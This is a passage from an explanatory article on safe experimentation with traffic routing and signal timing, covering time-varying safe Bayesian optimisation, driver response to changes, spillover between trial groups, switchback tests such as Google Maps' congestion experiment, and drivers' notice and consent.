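where $\overline{c}_t(x)$ is the upper bound on its complaint rate and $L_x$ is the slope limit for the settings.
4. Choose the next trial from the safe set as SafeOpt does.

In the earlier SafeOpt example, the baseline had an upper bound of 4.5% on complaints, the limit was 6%, and the search could certify settings up to 0.05 from the baseline. If complaints can rise by 0.3 percentage points per time step, TVSafeOpt can certify settings only up to 0.04 away. Each further step without fresh evidence reduces that distance by another 0.01. After four such steps only the baseline remains, and after a fifth the safe set is empty and the algorithm stops. Drivers will still need routes, so the operator has to decide in advance what the service should fall back on.

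Li and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, every configuration in the safe set meets the limits throughout the search. The proof makes assumptions similar to SafeOpt's about the noise, the slope limit and the starting configurations, which must initially meet the limits with some margin. It also requires the kernel and the bound on the norm to hold over time as well as over the settings, and $L(t)$ to be a valid limit on how fast the constrained quantities can change.

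Li and colleagues also prove that the search finds a nearly optimal configuration, but only during a period when the problem has stopped changing.

In an artificial test with two settings, the safe region moved back and forth, and the starting configuration was unsafe at time steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt still classified it as safe, while TVSafeOpt removed it from its safe set. TVSafeOpt's total shortfall from the best possible results was 77.3% smaller than SafeOpt's. In a second test, on a model of three gas compressors with changing demand, TVSafeOpt had 73.9% fewer violations in its safe sets than SafeOpt, but it covered 40% less of the truly safe region and its total shortfall was 74.9% larger.

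TVSafeOpt reduced violations in the compressor test without eliminating them. The appendix on the experiments gives a version that omits the slope limits, which are hard to estimate, but the proof does not cover it. Neither test involved traffic. On a road, the limit on change over time, $L(t)$, would have to allow for a crash that blocks a main street within seconds, and a value that large might leave no configuration certified. Simply giving older evidence less weight also suits daily traffic badly, because yesterday's rush hour is better evidence about today's rush hour than a trial at noon today. An operator could combine the two remedies by including the number of cars as an input and reducing the weight of old evidence slowly.

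### Why the first day's result can mislead

Drivers also respond to a change after experiencing it. If new signal timings make a road faster, people may switch to it over the following days or drive instead of taking the bus. A one-day trial measures the new timings before traffic has adjusted to them.

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*, simulate this response with two equations. Write $T_t$ for the time a trip costs on day $t$, in hours, and $\hat T_t$ for the time drivers expect. With the values the researchers used,

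$$\hat T_{t+1}=\tfrac23\hat T_t+\tfrac13 T_t,\qquad F_t=F^{\min}+(F^{\text{ref}}-F^{\min})\,e^{3(T^{\text{ref}}-\hat T_t)} .$$

$F_t$ is the number of people who drive, $F^{\min}$ is the number who drive no matter how slow the trip is, and $F^{\text{ref}}$ is the number who drive when they expect the trip to take the reference time $T^{\text{ref}}$.

Suppose new timings save six minutes, but drivers still expect the reference time. On the first day, the number of drivers is unchanged and everyone saves the full six minutes. The next day, drivers expect to save two minutes, and the flexible part of demand is 10.5% higher. If the six-minute saving lasted, that part would eventually be 35% higher, but the extra cars reduce the saving. The error can also go the other way. Some drivers harmed by a change stop using the road, so complaints may fall in the second week even though the timings are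 as bad as before.

Jiang and colleagues propose a controller that changes signal timings slightly each day. It observes the day's traffic, simulates 50 slightly different timings against the estimated demand, and adjusts the signals in the direction that should help. Drivers respond, and the process repeats. The aim is a timing that no small adjustment would improve, given the traffic that timing produces. This may not be the best timing overall, because the controller does not compare how demand would respond to different timings.

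The test was run entirely in simulation, covering 60 days in downtown Denver and controlling 28 of 39 signals. Demand and congestion fluctuated a lot from day to day even when the timings never changed, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, a good day could easily look like the result of better timings. The gradual method gave the best results overall and kept demand steadier. On the last day, average delay was at most ten seconds at 16 of the 28 junctions and above 20 seconds at only one. Restarting a trust-region Bayesian search every 15 days gave worse results than running it once.

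Some of the benefit seems to come from making changes gradually. With the same initial demand for every method, the average wait was 248.7 seconds under the original timings and 218.8 under the new method, but a damped version of a formula from 1958 gave 219.3. In lighter traffic the new method led more clearly, at 184.4 seconds against 203.4. SUMO served as both the "real" city and the controller's simulator, and the equations above generated the demand. The experiment therefore shows how a first-day result can mislead if drivers behave this way, but not how quickly Denver's drivers would respond. CrowdNav can't show the effect on demand at all, because it doesn't model drivers choosing to stay at home.

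### Treated and untreated cars on the same roads

During a gradual release, cars in the trial share the same streets as those still on the baseline, so one driver's route changes another's journey. Researchers call this spillover or interference, and it can make a comparison between the two groups misleading.

In a simple example, 100 cars can each take one of two roads. The main road takes $10+0.1n$ minutes with $n$ cars on it, and the side road takes $12+0.1n$. *Online Learning for Traffic Navigation in Congested Networks* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of straight-line relation between the number of travellers on a street and its average travel time. The baseline sends every car down the main road, and the trial configuration sends its cars down the side road.

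| Cars using the trial configuration | Time for baseline cars | Time for trial cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 minutes | None |
| 10 | 19 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 | None | 22 minutes |

With ten cars in the trial, the new configuration appears to save six minutes, because the side road is fast only when few cars use it. If the operator then gives the configuration to every driver, each trip takes two minutes longer than before the experiment.

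Spillover can also hide harm. If trial cars block a junction and complaints rise from 4% to 8% in both the trial and baseline groups, the difference between the groups stays at zero. A stopping rule based on that difference would not raise an alarm.

The same problem occurs in other congested systems. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) shows that when a test changes how one group uses a data network, it can change conditions for the other group. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) notes that such interactions invalidate the usual analysis of randomised trials in services such as ride-hailing. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports simulations using routes from four services, including Google Maps and TomTom. As more cars followed the recommendations, the routes concentrated on fewer roads.

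### Switching the whole city back and forth

An operator can avoid mixing the groups by giving every car the same configuration for a period and then switching. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), on Google's research site, describes one the company ran on real roads.

The researchers chose about 100 congested road segments in each of ten US cities. For six months, Google Maps alternated daily between its normal routing and a version that steered trips away from those segments. Under 2% of observed trips received a different recommendation. The median increase in speed was about 2% on the targeted segments and 0.35% across all affected segments, including those that took the diverted traffic. According to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), the alternative routes took on average about 30 seconds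 longer than the fastest ones.

Because the researchers measured roads, their results include drivers who don't use Google Maps. Alternating the two versions every day also balances the days of the week, since a Monday with one version is followed a week later by a Monday with the other. But the average for all affected roads can improve while one residential street gets worse.

Switching does not remove the leftover queues described earlier. Statisticians call this effect of one period on the next carry-over, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces its first formal discussion to William Cochran in 1939. If a queue takes half an hour to clear and each period lasts 100 minutes, discarding the affected results loses 30% of the data. Switching once a day, at four in the morning, leaves fewer queues but provides only about 180 periods in six months.

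*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes this trade-off between switching often, which keeps the comparison balanced over time, and waiting for earlier effects to fade. Its design runs each version for a random length of time. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) provides tests for carry-over that lasts longer than the experimenter assumed. It also uses a rideshare simulation to study how period length affects the chance of detecting a real effect.

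Drivers can remember a configuration after its queues have cleared. In Jiang and colleagues' equation, yesterday's trip has a weight of one-third in today's expectation and the trip before that has two-ninths. If the operator switches configurations every day, drivers' expectations settle between those that each configuration would produce alone, so the operator can't observe the demand that would follow permanent adoption of either one. Periods of several weeks would help, but they would also leave drivers with a bad configuration for longer.

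A switchback also exposes the whole city to the trial setting at once. The operator should first test the setting on a small group to rule out severe harm, then alternate settings across the city to measure the overall effect, applying a stopping rule throughout.

### The drivers CrowdNav does not count

Only the cars that use the service, which CrowdNav calls smart cars, report trip overheads and complaints. Regular cars use SUMO's own router. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues simulated 400 regular and 350 smart cars, so the complaint constraint left out over half the drivers.

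Suppose a new configuration clears a main road for smart cars by moving traffic onto streets that regular cars use. Over 5,000 smart trips, complaints fall from 200 to 150. If regular cars make trips at the same rate, they complete about 5,700 in that time. If the share of regular drivers who are annoyed rises from 4% to 8%, about 229 more of them are annoyed. The total number of annoyed drivers then rises by about 179, even though the measured complaint rate falls from 4% to 3%. Regular drivers have no way to report complaints, so this problem is different from unequal reporting.

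Gradual release leaves even more people out of the measurements. In the 2018 method, the software analyses trip overheads only from cars in the trial, so at the 10% stage it leaves out the other 90% of smart cars, which use the same roads. CrowdNav's complaint data does not cover pedestrians, cyclists or residents at any stage. Ricardo Olea, a San Francisco traffic engineer cited by unwire.hk, warns that navigation software sometimes sends cars through residential streets or others unsuited to through traffic.

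In the simulator, the remedy is to record every car's trip time, including regular cars. A real operator would need speeds and queue lengths from road sensors, or data from the city, for every street that might receive diverted traffic.

Explorers, by contrast, do report complaints. A service needs some of the data they collect because, as Gollapudi and colleagues note, what a platform can learn about travel times depends on where it sends people. But an average can hide their complaints, as it hid those of the badly affected district in the earlier example of a trial that met its limit.

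### Limits for each group and turns at exploring

The earlier remedy for that district, a separate limit, also works for other groups. Let $c_g(x)$ be the complaint rate of group $g$ under configuration $x$, and $x_0$ the baseline. The operator can require

$$c_g(x)-c_g(x_0)\le d\quad\text{for every group } g,$$

where $d$ is the largest acceptable increase. Groups could include explorers, other smart cars and each area of the city. Regular cars need a limit on slow trips instead, since they send no complaints.

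Small groups make this constraint noisy. If 5,000 trips divide evenly among 20 areas, each has 250. At a 4% complaint rate, each area would have about ten complaints, and its estimated rate would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If nothing had changed and the areas were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator can use stricter tests, which take longer to detect harm, or rely on trip times, which carry more information than complaints. A simpler safeguard for explorers is to have the router estimate the detour before departure and refuse any that adds more than, say, three minutes.

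Rotation spreads the remaining burden. Suppose each driver makes ten trips a week and the router picks 10% of trips at random for exploration. Drivers average one exploring trip a week, but 7% get three or more. A router that keeps count can give each driver exactly one, but it has to record who took which detours, which reduces their privacy. Equal turns also don't mean equal harm, because a five-minute delay matters more to someone on the way to hospital than to someone out for a drive. Residents can't take turns unless the service rotates the streets that receive diverted traffic, and streets beside schools may need a permanent exemption.

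### Notice, consent and opting out

The Google experiment drew criticism because drivers did not know that the app might be giving them a slower route. RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a commentary on a conservative US site, objects that nobody asked the drivers and that outsiders can't inspect the data. The Dutch site iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* reports that Google would not tell the news site SFGATE whether local authorities knew about the test.

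According to unwire.hk, the researchers emphasise that drivers could ignore the suggested route or use another app. But a driver who assumes that the suggested route is the fastest has little reason to do either. Telling drivers that a service sometimes lengthens their trips to improve traffic would let them allow for the extra time or refuse, and it takes the operator very little effort.

The app can give users a general notice that it runs routing tests and how much time a test may add, without revealing which days are affected. This avoids most of the risk that drivers who expect a detour may reject it and spoil the experiment. Port raises a harder objection to notice in *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, an Estonian radio commentary. He observes that a large and lasting improvement attracts new cars until the benefit disappears, and suggests that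 a small one may survive because people don't notice it. That is a reason to keep changes small, as the Google researchers did, but a weak reason for secrecy, because drivers respond to the traffic they experience whether or not anyone has told them about the test.

An opt-out shifts the burden to the drivers who remain in the trial. If the service needs explorers for 10% of all trips and half its drivers opt out, the others must explore on 20% of theirs. Drivers who opt out still benefit from the data. Those who remain may also be more patient or in less of a hurry, so they would complain less than everyone else would. Asking for explicit consent in advance would probably make both problems worse, since many users never respond. A reasonable compromise is a general notice for small delays, an easy opt-out from exploring, and explicit consent for detours long enough to make someone late.

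None of this gives a choice to regular drivers or residents, who never installed the app. A city government can act for them if it learns of the test beforehand and can exclude streets or stop the trial. California's legislature has passed a bill, AB 2015, that would require the state to study, with local governments, how navigation apps affect congestion, infrastructure and safety. In September 2026 the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. The report would be due by January 2028, but it would not by itself give a city the power to stop a trial.
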